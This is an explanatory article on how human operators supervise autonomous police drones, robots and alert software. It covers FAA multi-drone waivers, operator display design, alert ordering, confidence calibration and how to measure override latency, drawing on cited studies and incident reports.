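# Human supervision of autonomous police systems: operator displays, override latency and the escalation of uncertainty

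## Which police machines act on their own, and what does their human supervisor do?

Police forces use a growing number of machines that do part of a task on their own. A drone may fly itself from a rooftop to the address of an emergency call, and software may detect gunshots or search camera images for a wanted person's face. A human supervisor, called the operator, watches one or more of these systems and can change or stop what they do. Most of the technical knowledge about this supervision comes from aviation and from the psychology of people who monitor automated equipment, because police forces have published few measurements of their own.

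### Drones, ground robots and alert software

Drones are the most autonomous police machines. In a "drone as first responder" programme, a department keeps drones at fixed sites, often in rooftop docks, and sends one to an emergency call, in many cases before any officer arrives. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the flights. Its *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025), a list of answers for applicants, describes "drone as first responder" as a concept with no flight rules of its own. Police usually use the term for a semi-autonomous flight beyond the pilot's sight.

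Current drones from the US manufacturer Skydio can plot a route around buildings to a destination that someone has picked, fly it, come back and land, according to Player and Stoltz (2026), who both work for the company. Their *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* describes these functions (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight"). Another Skydio function, Shadow, follows a person or vehicle. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, rated its tracking at the level of a novice or intermediate pilot, according to *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026), a conference report by the police trade outlet Police1. The operator still chooses whom or what to follow, and in most departments a person decides whether to send the drone.

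Most ground robots are less independent. The most common type is a bomb-disposal machine on tracks or wheels, which an officer drives by remote control while watching its camera feed. Four-legged robots balance and place their feet on their own, but an officer usually chooses where they go. Some wheeled security robots can patrol a mapped route alone, and New York's police tried one in a subway station in 2023.

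The best-known use of force by a police robot involved no autonomy. In July 2016 Dallas police attached an explosive charge to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it by remote control towards a gunman who had killed five officers, and detonated the charge, killing him. Officers chose the target, the route and when to detonate. In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use remotely controlled robots for lethal force in extreme cases, then reversed itself about a week later. No police robot is publicly known to have selected a person and used lethal force on its own.

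Alert software moves nothing, but it makes some decisions on its own. Gunshot detection compares the times at which a bang reaches several microphones, works out where it came from, and classifies it as gunfire or something else. Face matching compares a face with a set of stored photographs and returns those that score as similar. Weapon detection searches video for the shape of a gun. Usually a person looks at or listens to the alert before officers act on it, and in some gunshot and weapon systems the vendor's own staff make the first check. But people check only the alerts, so the software in effect dismisses anything below its alert threshold without human review.

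These families are also becoming less distinct, because one machine's alert can now launch another machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Flock drones with cameras deployed as first responders in some US cities*, drones sold by the police-technology company Flock can launch from their docks in response to a 911 call, a licence-plate match or a gunshot alert.

### One drone call, from the telephone to the dock

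Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program* describes a 2026 call reporting a man in the street, yelling and waving a gun. Several patrol cars sped toward the scene, and a drone pilot monitoring incoming 911 calls launched a drone from a fire station less than a mile away.

That pilot, a police officer, had already made the first decision, which was to send a drone. Who makes this decision varies by department. *Drone as First Responder*, a brief by CJTTEC, a technology evaluation centre funded by the US Justice Department, describes the process in Brookhaven, Georgia. The communications operator listens to the live call, runs through a mental checklist and requests a drone, and a pilot on a rooftop launches it. So the operator can decline to request a drone, and the pilot can decline to fly it, for instance because of the weather. Orlando also uses software, which picks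 out words related to incidents such as gunfire or a burglary while the caller is still speaking. Staff in the crime centre then judge whether the incident meets the criteria for a launch, as Police1's *The hidden return on DFR* (2026) reported from a session sponsored by Skydio.

Orlando's alert is a simple case of escalation, which in this field means that a machine passes a decision to a human because it is unsure or because it has no permission to decide. (Police officers generally use the word for a confrontation that grows more violent. The two senses have nothing to do with each other.)

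CJTTEC classifies drone launches into three types. A pilot can launch the drone from beside it or from a distant control room, or an outside sensor such as a gunshot detector can trigger the launch with minimal human involvement. Miami Beach has been trying the third type for traffic stops. When an officer requests backup, the officer's body camera broadcasts its position, and a drone can take off and fly there with no manual flight input. Most flights in Miami Beach remain manual.

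The remote pilot can override the drone during the flight. An override is any human action that stops, replaces or takes over what the machine is doing. Player and Stoltz describe one click that gives the pilot manual control of a single drone, and another that makes all the drones pause, descend or return. CJTTEC notes that flight software also lets a second user take over the piloting, and that staff may redirect a drone in mid-air when a more urgent call comes in. A dispatcher, patrol officer or commander without access to that software has to ask someone who has it. *sUAS (DRONE)*, the written policy of the Waltham Police Department in Massachusetts, gives the remote pilot in command final authority over the operation and safety of the flight.

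With the drone over the scene in Dallas, the pilot radioed that the man had a mobile phone in his right hand and nothing in the other, and described his clothes and direction. The officers switched off their lights and sirens. The pilot's report gave the approaching officers second-hand situation awareness, a grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. Dallas pilots can also send officers a link to the video. The FAA's *Drone Debrief* quotes a New York police official describing how officers followed a drone's pictures on a tablet during a home invasion in Queens.

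Officers on the ground can ask the pilot for a better view. In another Dallas incident, the pilot lowered the drone at their request to see through an upper-floor window. Commanders intervene by changing the size or urgency of the response. In Orlando, when a single caller reports possible gunfire and the drone finds no activity, the department can send fewer officers to investigate and have them respond less urgently.

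Some departments go further and let the drone replace an officer's visit. Cincinnati's police chief of staff said that a field officer was called off in 21% of cases. In a two-month trial with 162 emergency calls, Fort Worth cleared 11 without sending anyone, according to city figures reported by Tom's Hardware. In Britain, by contrast, the superintendent who leads the national trials says the drone goes ahead of officers and never instead of them, in the National Police Chiefs' Council article *Transforming Policing from Above*. The difference matters for supervision because, when the drone replaces the visit, nobody arrives later to notice what the camera missed.

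The drone then returns home because the pilot recalls it, its battery runs low, or it has a lost link, meaning that the radio or network connection between operator and machine has failed. A machine's fallback behaviour is what it does by itself when no human answer or command arrives. A 2022 case report on a flight in Revere, Massachusetts, which the ACLU of Massachusetts (2022) has put online, lists both a fallback and an override: a drone that loses communications or its satellite position must return to a set place and land, and the pilot must abort the flight if unpredicted obstacles or emergencies arise. The return has to work without the pilot, whereas the abort depends on the pilot noticing the problem.

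Returning home is a sensible fallback for the people underneath, but it can leave officers at the scene without a view they were relying on. The drone also sometimes fails to land in its dock. Bry said this happened on about one flight in 100 when Skydio introduced the current model, and that the company had cut the rate to about one in 1,000. Both figures come from the manufacturer, and a drone that misses its dock may still land safely elsewhere.

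After the landing, staff record the mission. Brookhaven publishes the flight path, the address and a summary of the incident.

### Approval, veto and review

A single call like this one involves three supervisory arrangements, so labelling a whole drone programme with one of them is a mistake.

Under prior approval, the machine acts only after a person agrees. Orlando's launches work this way, and so does a face match that an officer must confirm before stopping anyone. The person can prevent the act altogether, but waiting for approval adds some delay. The known weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The approval step protects very little if the approver agrees to nearly everything.

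Under a veto arrangement, the machine proceeds unless someone stops it. For example, software steers the flight to the scene, and the pilot steps in when something looks wrong. A sensor-triggered launch also fits this arrangement if somebody is watching when it happens. The machine proceeds even if the pilot failed to object because they were looking at a different screen. The veto's usefulness is therefore limited by how well the display reveals a problem and how much time is left to act.

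When a supervisor only reviews a machine's acts afterwards, nobody is in a position to stop them, and people learn of them from a record. Some acts have to be supervised this way because they happen too fast or too often for a person to rule on each. Charlton's *Multi-Drone Operations*, written for Skydio's marketing side, reports more than 4,500 occasions up to February 2026 on which the software kept drones apart from one another or from other aircraft, with no reported failures. These are the vendor's figures, and a near miss that nobody noticed would not appear in them. Review can't help the person affected by a flight, though it can change the next flight or lead to someone being disciplined.

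It therefore matters which arrangement covers which act. A department can truthfully say that a human approves every launch, while the software picks the route subject to a human veto and handles conflicts with other aircraft subject only to review. If the department later lets gunshot alerts launch drones directly, the launch moves from approval to veto, although the equipment and staff may look the same.

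### From one drone per pilot to four

Until recently, each US police drone needed its own pilot. A department needs an FAA waiver to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight. The waiver permits flights that the normal rules forbid, on listed conditions. In July 2025 the FAA still described its standard police waiver as based on one pilot per drone, and said it would evaluate more drones per pilot case by case.

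The FAA gave the first such approval to a police force in September 2025, when it allowed the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department to have one pilot oversee up to four Skydio drones. Skydio's summary, *Part 107 Certificate of Waiver*, lists a ceiling of 200 feet in open air, a range of three miles, and a parachute requirement for flight over people. Twelve more public safety agencies followed in March 2026, including the police of New York City, San Francisco and Omaha, according to Skydio (Player and Stoltz). DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, noted that the announcement omitted each waiver's conditions.

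Accounts differ on how routine this permission has become. Player and Stoltz write that the FAA has created a streamlined process. But in *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, Zoldi reports that FAA officials told police and fire agencies that spring that requests from public safety agencies were still reviewed case by case, with a typical limit of about four drones per pilot. Both accounts can be true if a standard application still leads to an individual judgement. The FAA does grant the permission. Its *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for the Revere police, in force from July 2026, lets one pilot control up to four drones.

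By August 2026 Bry was saying that more than 100 agencies had been "enabled" for flights with several drones. This is the seller's figure, and Police1 added that it does not mean all of them run large autonomous fleets. The FAA's public list of waivers had grown to 1,600 entries by late 2026, but it cannot confirm this figure because it does not show how many drones each waiver allows. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, counted over 1,000 agencies with the basic waiver by February 2026, but noted that some had not yet launched a programme.

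The reason for the change is staffing. Bry's example was a fleet of 168 drones, which would need 168 operators at one per drone. Charlton lists more modest uses: a fresh drone relieves one whose battery is running down, a second drone goes to another call nearby, or one watches a building from outside while another looks around inside. Charlton also concedes that a waiver only grants permission, and that a department still needs rules for when to fly several drones. The number the FAA allows does not establish how many a person can supervise well.

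### What sets police work apart

Much of the evidence on supervising automation comes from cockpits, cars and control rooms, and three features of police work limit how far it applies to police systems.

Unlike an airline passenger, who has bought a ticket, a resident whose garden lies below a police drone's route has not agreed to be under its camera. EFF cites leaked San Francisco police footage in which drones observed innocent people for minutes without their knowledge. People who don't know about the drone cannot report that it has the wrong person, which removes one ordinary way to correct mistakes. EFF also cites an analysis of flights in Chula Vista, California, which found that many answered low-risk calls about loud music, mental health or homeless people. An FAA official quoted by Zoldi said that agencies regularly ask for waivers in the name of safety when the effect would be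 to shift danger from officers to bystanders.

Police drone programmes in Dallas and in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, split authority between the drone operators and the officers on the ground. In Dallas the pilots choose the calls and fly the drones, but the sergeant in charge insists that they "don't make decisions. They give information." The officers who decide whether to stop someone or draw a weapon are elsewhere, with a narrower view and less time. In Jefferson Parish, a drone can keep a suspected thief's car in sight while deputies choose where to stop it. In both programmes one person watches and another acts, whereas an airline captain both sees the instruments and holds the controls. The radio between the two can fail or garble a location.

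Recalling a drone cannot undo a search of the wrong man, an arrest at gunpoint or a shot, so a successful override must also stop officers from acting on a mistaken report. Suppose the Dallas error had been reversed, and the pilot had reported a gun, then zoomed in and recognised a phone. The pilot could recall the drone with one click, but the officers already driving towards the man would still have to hear the correction, believe it and act on it before they reached him.

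## What should the operator's display show in real time?

Remote pilots have to notice a mistake before they can correct it, and the display is almost the only place they can notice one. In July 2026 the FAA issued waiver 107W-2026-00880 to Public Service Electric & Gas, a New Jersey utility whose pilots may each fly up to four drones beyond their sight. Although the waiver wasn't issued to a police force, its display clause gives a concrete minimum as a starting point.

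### Eight live values and four alerts

The control station must show the drone's altitude, position, direction of flight, ground speed and distance from the station in real time, along with the strength of its control signal and the condition of its satellite navigation signal and battery. The station must also alert the pilot, by sound, sight or both, if the system's performance degrades, the drone leaves its geofence (the software boundary around its permitted area), the control link fails, or something intrudes. The waiver leaves the details to the company's application, so it gives no figure for how weak a signal must be to trigger an alert.

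When one pilot flies several drones, another provision requires each controller to have a conspicuous marking that identifies its aircraft, so that the pilot is less likely to send a command to the wrong one. Someone must also monitor a receiver that picks up position broadcasts from other aircraft, and a mobile phone does not count as a receiver.

These values describe the aircraft's condition and location. That suits a utility, because its drones fly preplanned routes within defined sites and the pilot already knows what each drone is meant to do. A police drone following a person on foot has no preplanned route, and all eight values could look normal while it follows the wrong person.

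A police display needs to show the machine's current goal. A drone moving east might be following someone, searching for someone or flying home, and its speed and heading look the same in each case. If it is following someone, the operator needs to see a still image of the person, the time somebody selected them, and the emergency call that led to the selection. The operator also needs to see the software's confidence that it is still following the same person.

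The display should also show the drone's next action and the time left to intervene, so that the operator can object before the drone acts. It should show who else has received the drone's information, because they will need any correction too.

### Awareness of the scene and of the machine

In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley published the standard account of situation awareness, which divides it into three levels called perception, comprehension and projection. Each level depends on the one before. A drone pilot who has not seen the battery reading cannot judge whether the charge is enough for the trip home, or predict when it will have to leave.

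Chen, Barnes and colleagues applied a similar division to the information that a machine gives about itself. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, a US Army Research Laboratory project, uses "agent" to mean software or a robot that makes some of its own choices. Its levels are the agent's current actions and plans, its reasoning, and its projection of future outcomes. Endsley's levels describe what the operator understands about the whole situation, so an operator who understands a drone's plan perfectly may still fall short on them by misreading the street below.

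For perception, a police display must show the live video, the waiver's eight values, the current goal and the image of the person the drone is following. Most of this also belongs to the first level of the SAT model.

To understand what the system is doing, the operator needs to see the reasons for its actions, and numbers already converted into a usable form. "Turning back: battery" explains a movement that might otherwise look like a fault. "Six minutes left on scene" is more useful than "battery 41%" because the operator doesn't have to work out the time from the battery level, the distance home and the wind.

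For projection, the display needs to show the drone's intended path, its next action, the time until that action, and the time until somebody else acts on the drone's information. None of the waiver's eight values concerns the future, and its four alerts report conditions that already exist. The record of who has been told what doesn't fit neatly into either scheme, because it describes other people's awareness.

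Several experiments have tested whether showing more of this information helps. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) used displays that added the SAT levels one at a time for a robot that accompanies soldiers. One display showed only the robot's status, another added its reasoning, and a third added its projections.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested whether people reject bad advice at three levels of transparency. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission the software recommended a best plan and a backup. In three of every eight missions, the software was wrong because of outside information such as the commander's intentions. Participants made better choices as transparency increased, and neither their workload nor their response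 times rose.

*Human/AI collaborations improve via Army Research Laboratory program* (Iriarte, 2018), a trade-press account of the laboratory's work, reported that more transparency helped people both accept correct plans and reject wrong ones. The rejections matter most for supervision, because a display that only made people more trusting would also lead them to accept more correct plans. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (Chan, 2017), a student thesis, likewise treats knowing when to reject the agent's decision as part of the supervisor's job.

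Chen and colleagues found that performance improved with transparency across their studies, and that people rated the more transparent agents as more trustworthy. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulator studies run by the laboratory that developed the model. Three errors in eight missions is also far more than a police force would tolerate from a working product. People who see an error every few minutes have good reason to keep reading the explanations, but they may stop after a month without an error.

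### What police officers asked for

Two studies from 2026 put this question to police officers directly. Puqi Zhou of George Mason University led both, with several of the same co-authors, and the officers came from some of the same departments. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

In *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026) asked focus groups of eight officers in total, from five Virginia agencies, how they search for missing people and how a fleet of cheap ground robots might help. The sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and the researchers took written notes instead of recordings to protect confidentiality.

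Search commanders said they constantly revise their plans as teams report sightings or areas where they found nothing. They use a patchwork of mapping tools and a reference book on how lost people behave, while trying to keep every team up to date.

The researchers derived six design requirements from these discussions. Routes should adapt to new reports, robots should need little supervision, and commanders should be able to assign robots and people in the same way on a map. The system should also have an editable profile of the missing person, image search with adjustable sensitivity, and a record of who approved each change.

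When software proposes a change of plan, the display should show the commander what changed, what triggered the change and what remains uncertain. This is the most useful requirement for a live display, and it would suit a police drone equally well. However, it is a proposal from focus groups, and the researchers built no prototype to test it.

Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, built a display for video from multiple ground robots. They first surveyed and interviewed five officers, one of whom could open four videos at once but could not fully make sense of each. The officers wanted an overview that put the most important events first and gave a reason for each alert. They also asked for a linked map and timeline, a search by clothing or vehicle type, and a shared place for notes.

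The researchers then filmed 156 staged incidents on a university campus, using 22 student actors and a remotely driven robot. Their prototype, MRVS, used a version of Google's Gemini model to analyze the footage in short segments. For each suspected incident, it produced a card with a key image, the event type, a description, the reason for the flag, and a confidence label of high, medium or low. An officer could click the card to jump to that moment in the video.

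Nine officers tried MRVS in sessions of 75 to 120 minutes. They looked for a reported fight on a bridge, reviewed the alerts from one shift and searched for suspects from witness descriptions. All nine completed the tasks without help and felt the prototype was less work than watching all the footage. Six said the cards let them dismiss many false alarms at a glance. But the researchers did not measure whether the officers were faster with MRVS than with their existing tools, and the footage was recorded, so no officer had to control a robot while reading the cards.

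The software raised many false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged segments that really contained an incident, averaged 0.473. Recall, the share of incident segments that the software flagged, averaged 0.663. The unmodified Gemini model had higher precision (0.696) but much lower recall (0.359). The researchers deliberately accepted more false alarms to miss fewer incidents.

Their results imply roughly one false flag for every 100 seconds of video. An operator with four live feeds would get one about every 25 seconds. On an ordinary patrol, a larger share of the flags would probably be false, because incidents would be rarer than in the test video, where actors staged them in about a third of the segments. If only one segment in 100 contained an incident, and the software's error rates stayed the same, about one flag in 50 would be correct.

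### An alert that discouraged intervention

Alerts can also change behaviour in ways their designers did not expect. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to watch videos from simulated fleets of three to nine automated vehicles and call a remote driver when a vehicle needed one. Each video had a coloured border, where green meant the vehicle was moving, amber meant it had stopped but probably only temporarily, and red meant it might be stuck. The border turned amber after ten seconds at a standstill. A stopwatch showed how long the vehicle had been stopped, and a short text message gave the reason.

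In each trial, the researchers did not turn the border amber for one vehicle's final event. Participants called for help more often without this cue, whether or not the vehicle needed it. The researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help.

Amber seems to have reassured participants that the vehicle had registered its own stop. That discouraged some unnecessary calls, but also some necessary ones. The alert was missing only at the end of a trial, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the difference. Participants had also learned to expect amber, so they may have taken its absence for a fault.

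The text message had a stronger effect than the colour. Participants called for help 92% of the time when a vehicle requested it, and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it did not. This works well as long as the vehicle detects its own problems. A vehicle with an undetected fault sends no request, so most supervisors will leave it alone.

Participants also became more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still (correlation 0.83). Over half of the unnecessary calls came while passengers were getting in or out. This took 45 seconds on average, and the screen didn't show their progress. Some participants suggested update messages or a camera inside the vehicle. A police drone that hovers for a long time raises the same doubt about whether it is making progress, so its display should show how long it has been waiting and what it is waiting for.

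Bogg and Birrell suggest that a vehicle should send a confirmation when everything is going to plan and no message when it is unsure. This seems a poor rule for police drones. An operator who receives no message would have to guess whether the drone is unsure or its radio has failed, and those problems call for different responses.

### Putting alerts in order

When several alerts arrive together, the display should list them by deadline, soonest first, and order those with similar deadlines by the severity of the possible harm. The deadline is the end of the time budget, which runs from the event that calls for an override to the last moment when someone can prevent the harm.

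MRVS instead ranks alerts by type of event, using categories based on officers' ratings. Someone holding a weapon is an emergency, while loitering is advisory. This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't account for how soon the operator must act. One drone might have six minutes before its battery forces it home, while another has led officers towards the wrong man, whom they will reach in 40 seconds. The mistaken identity should come first, even if the software classes the man's behaviour as minor. Some events should be recorded without an alert, such as skateboarding, which one officer said "isn't alert-worthy, but it matters later".

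Alerts can also grow stronger in steps. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) describes a design of this kind for drones that film herds of wild animals. The software estimates the share of animals with raised heads, an early sign that the herd may run. A yellow indicator appears silently as the share nears a set limit. If the share exceeds the limit in three consecutive frames, the indicator turns red and a single chime sounds. After ten more seconds, a prompt starts to flash. Requiring three frames prevents a single misread frame from triggering the red alert.

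In recordings of seven flights, the animals ran in four, and the software detected raised heads an average of 51 seconds before they did. The pilot's response was simulated, so the test measured how much warning was available, not whether people would use it. The operator can adjust the limit with a slider, because animals accustomed to people raise their heads more often without running. In a police control room, an operator could use a similar slider to quieten an annoying alert and leave it that way for the next shift, so the display needs to show the current setting.

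An alert should be visible whichever screen the operator has open. Holmqvist and Olsson (2024), in *UI for Remote Operation of Drones*, a master's thesis written with the Swedish Sea Rescue Society, put a tab for each drone in a bar that stays visible on every screen. The tab turns red when its drone needs attention. If a drone loses its connection, the interface displays a message that the drone has entered its fail-safe mode, with suggestions for what it could do once the connection returns.

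A single failure can also trigger several alerts at once. When a radio link drops, the control signal, the drone's reported position and its video may all disappear within a second or two. The display should group the resulting alerts under "lost link" and show which fallback behaviour has begun. Otherwise the operator has to work out that the three alerts have the same cause.

### Frozen and delayed pictures

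The waiver's alert clause does not mention video, although degraded video could arguably count as degraded system performance. For police work, the display should have a separate alert for it. A frozen image of a quiet street looks the same as a live one. Delayed video is even harder to recognise because people in it keep moving. The speed and battery readings may also keep changing after the video has stopped, which makes the whole screen look live.

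The display can reveal delayed or frozen video by showing the age of the picture. The camera or drone stamps each frame with the time of capture, and the display subtracts that time from the current time. The stamp must be added before transmission, because a clock added by the control station would keep running over a frozen frame. The clocks on the drone and at the control station must also agree. An officer in the video study by Zhou and colleagues had seen footage marked 2 a.m. that clearly showed daylight.

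Once the picture is too old, the display should make this impossible to miss, for instance by removing the colour and printing "Picture 5 seconds old" across it. It should keep the last frame on the screen, because that frame shows where the person was. It should not draw a current tracking box on an old picture, because the two would show different moments.

The age at which displayed data becomes too old depends on the task. A person running at five metres per second covers 25 metres in five seconds, which is enough to get round a corner, while the same delay hardly matters for a view of a parked car. These recommendations rest on engineering judgement. Nobody appears to have published a study that compares different warnings about old data by testing them with police operators.

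### Why a raw confidence score can mislead

Suppose the display puts a box around a man and labels it "0.91". The number may be the software's confidence that the shape is a person, or it may measure how closely the shape resembles the man the drone was following a moment ago. The operator probably wants to know how likely this is to be the man the caller described, which the number may not measure at all.

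A score can measure the right thing and still be wrong as a probability. It is well calibrated when the confidence it shows matches how often the machine is right. If alerts marked 90% are correct only 60% of the time, the score is badly calibrated, and an operator who takes it literally will check too little.

In the MRVS prototype, the language model rated its own confidence in each flag as high, medium or low, and the display showed that label unchanged. Officers valued the labels, and one detective said that a high label would let them rely more on the detection and "just validate". Zhou and colleagues cited earlier evidence that language models can express their uncertainty reasonably well. But they measured accuracy across all flags together, not for each label, so their results do not show whether the high-confidence flags were accurate enough to justify a lighter check.

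A score may also be based on very little evidence. The wildlife system of Kline and colleagues ignores any animal whose behaviour it classifies with confidence below 0.5. If it can classify only three of nine animals, and one of those three has its head up, the reported share is one third. That exceeds the researchers' limit of 0.3, so a single animal could set off the alert. The system warns the operator when it can classify none of the animals, but not when it fails to classify most of them.

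A measured success rate would be more useful than a raw score, as long as it comes from similar conditions. In testing at night, 44% of the segments that MRVS flagged contained an incident. The display could show "Alerts like this are right about four times in ten at night", which would help the operator decide how much checking to do. That rate would apply only where incidents were as common as in the test. A short reason, such as "similar jacket, face not visible", also helps because the operator can compare it with the picture.

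### More elements or fewer?

Each addition to the display takes up some of the operator's attention, and an operator who is reading the drone's reasons is not watching the man's hands. Five of the nine officers who tried MRVS recommended splitting its interface into two views for smaller monitors, and the officers generally preferred a sparse screen with expandable parts. The search study by Zhou and colleagues also cites earlier research in which more detail made people more accurate but increased their mental load and slowed them down.

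The participants who watched vehicles wait for passengers intervened unnecessarily because they had too little information. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, extra information improved decisions without adding measurable workload. But those participants were choosing between plans, and an operator following a moving person may have no time to read an explanation.

A common compromise is to hide details until something goes wrong. This works for problems the machine can detect, such as a low battery. But when the tracking software switches to a different person without detecting the change, no alert appears. The operator can catch the error only by comparing the live picture with the original image of the person it was meant to follow.

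The display should therefore always show the elements that expose undetected errors: the live picture and its age, the image of the chosen person, the current goal and the next action. The waiver's eight values can be small, because the FAA's clause requires the station to show them in real time but sets no minimum size.

### When the drone loses sight of the person

Imagine that a caller has reported a man in a red jacket threatening people with a knife. A drone finds a man who fits the description, the operator selects him, and the drone follows him as he walks east. He goes under a railway bridge and does not come out. Two patrol cars are 90 seconds away. Eight seconds after he disappears, the display could look like this:

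| On the screen | Decision it serves |
| --- | --- |
| "Sight lost 8 seconds ago" replaces "Following" | Should I take control of the camera? |
| "Reason: hidden by bridge" | Should I wait for him to emerge or look elsewhere? |
| Picture age: 0.4 seconds | Is the street really empty now? |
| Image from the moment of selection, beside the last clear image showing trousers and shoes | Is a person who emerges the same man? |
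| Map with his last confirmed position and a circle for how far he could have gone | Which exits should the camera and the officers cover? |
| "Next: search north side in 12 seconds", with buttons to hold or change | Should I let the drone continue or override it? |
| "Patrol arrives in 90 seconds" | How long can I check before I must warn the officers? |
| "Officers last told: red jacket, walking east. Not told: sight lost" | Should I radio a correction? |
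| "Six minutes left on scene" | Do I need a second drone? |

The circle on the map has to grow with the time since the man was last detected. After eight seconds, he could be 12 metres from his last position at a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, or 40 metres away at a run. A fixed marker would suggest that he is still under the bridge.

The message to the officers comes first, because they are still looking for a man walking east. The operator could radio, "We've lost sight of him under the bridge," without waiting for the search to finish. A single chime is enough to draw attention to the change, and a continuous alarm would make the radio harder to hear.

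Now a man in a red jacket walks out on the north side. The software puts a box around him and labels it "Possible match: similar jacket". It should not simply resume following him, because the officers might then treat a resemblance as an identification and act on it.

The operator compares his trousers and shoes with the last clear image. An officer in the video study said that people easily change jackets after even a minor crime, but they don't usually change their shoes. The man in view has white shoes, not the black ones in the earlier image. The operator rejects the match, tells the officers that he is probably not the man they want, and sends the drone to the other side of the bridge.

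## What is override latency, and how can it be measured?

An operator who recognises a mistake still has to correct it before it does harm. Override latency is the time from the event that calls for an override until the machine is in a safe state. An override is in time if its latency is shorter than the time budget, which starts at the same event. Both figures depend heavily on when timing starts and stops, and under the definitions used in other fields it often starts late or stops early.

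### When the clock starts and stops

In a test, whoever introduces the fault knows exactly when it happened. After a real incident, somebody has to find that moment in the recordings, ideally by a rule agreed beforehand. If tracking software switches to the wrong man, for instance, timing should start at the first frame in which its tracking box surrounds him, even if no alarm sounds and the operator notices nothing odd for another ten seconds. A machine that is working correctly can also need an override, for example when a child runs underneath a drone as it lands.

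The safe state depends on what could go wrong. A drone heading for a crane is safe once it hovers clear of the crane with enough battery to get home. If the drone has led officers towards the wrong man, latency is measured until they acknowledge the correction. If the operator cancels the tracking at 6 seconds and the officers acknowledge the correction by radio at 25 seconds, the latency is 25 seconds.

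BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines the takeover time of an automated car as the time from the takeover request to a significant, intentional intervention by the driver. This excludes any time before the car asks for help and any time it needs to become safe after the driver intervenes. In air traffic management, according to *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications*, the overall reaction time usually runs from the detection of a possible conflict to the completion of the action that resolves it. This definition includes the manoeuvre but excludes any time before the conflict is detected.

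Measured override latency can depend heavily on when timing starts, as a fatal crash shows. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel to supervise it.

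The software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and recognised an emergency at 1.2 seconds, according to the trade news site Smart Cities Dive. Streetsblog (2019) reports that the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres away. The NTSB found from the car's data that the operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

Her latency to that first steering movement was therefore 5.58 seconds from the detection, 1.18 seconds from the software's recognition of an emergency, or 0.18 seconds from the alarm. The last figure is extraordinarily short, probably because she had begun to react to the road before the alarm sounded. The car's inward-facing camera showed her looking down at the centre console until about a second before impact.

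The clock should start when the car ought to have responded and didn't, rather than at detection, because a car that detects a pedestrian and slows down needs no override. Somebody has to judge that moment from the recordings. None of the three figures ends in a safe state. The operator braked about a second after the impact.

### Veto, stop and takeover

A veto rejects an action before the machine starts it, a stop interrupts an action under way, and a takeover replaces the machine's control with the operator's. According to the summary in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14(4) of the European Union's AI Act also lists overriding a system's output and stopping the system as separate abilities that a supervisor must have.

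Veto latency ends when the machine has cancelled the planned action. If the display shows that the drone will search the north side in 12 seconds, a veto must take effect within those 12 seconds. An operator who clicks "hold" after 11.9 seconds is too late if the command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive. The software should treat a late veto as a stop command instead of discarding it.

A stop demands the least of the operator, who needs to know only that something is wrong. The latency of a stop ends when the machine is at rest somewhere safe. Before taking over a drone, the operator also has to know where it is, how it is moving and what surrounds it. Timing of a takeover should continue after the operator gains control, because the operator may need several more seconds to fly clear.

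Manual control also adds the video delay to every correction. Mäe (2025), in *Sõiduki kaugjuhtimise viivituse mõõtmine*, an Estonian bachelor's thesis on delays in remote driving, cites earlier research that puts the practical limit at about 300 milliseconds (ms). Above that, drivers can no longer steer smoothly. They give a command, stop the vehicle and wait to see the result on the screen before giving the next one.

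A command that suited the scene the operator saw can also be wrong by the time it takes effect. *LAVQA* (2025), a framework for remote operators of self-driving vehicles, therefore judges a decision at the moment it takes effect. If the operator sees the scene at time t and the delay is τ, the decision is safe when the probability of no collision at t + τ exceeds 1 − λ, where λ is the accepted risk. With λ at 0.05, the probability has to be above 95%. For the same reason, a test should score an override that swerves into a second hazard as a failure, however quick it was.

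Where hovering is safe, an operator can gain time by stopping the drone before taking over, because they can then assess the situation after the danger has passed. Test logs should record whether each override was a veto or a takeover, because averaging quick vetoes with slow takeovers gives a figure that is typical of neither.

### The parts of the delay and how to time them

| Part | It ends when | How to time it |
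| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing and video delay | the event appears on the operator's screen | a flashing light at the camera and a light sensor at the screen |
| Noticing | the operator realises that something is wrong | an eye tracker gives the earliest possible moment |
| Understanding and deciding | the operator begins an input | the control station's log |
| Input | the operator has sent the correct command | the control station's log |
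| Command delay | the machine receives the command | a comparison of the station's log with the machine's |
| Execution | the machine is in a safe state | the machine's speed and position, or the radio recording |

Mäe used the flashing-light method to measure the video delay between a self-driving test car and a remote-driving console at the University of Tartu. An LED taped in front of one of the car's cameras switched on or off every second, and a light sensor at the console's screen detected the change. A small computer at each end logged the times, and both synchronised their clocks over the network. Mäe used only the moments when the LED came on, because the equipment registered darkness more slowly. Across 428 measurements, the delay averaged 149 ms and ranged from 44 to 1,355 ms.

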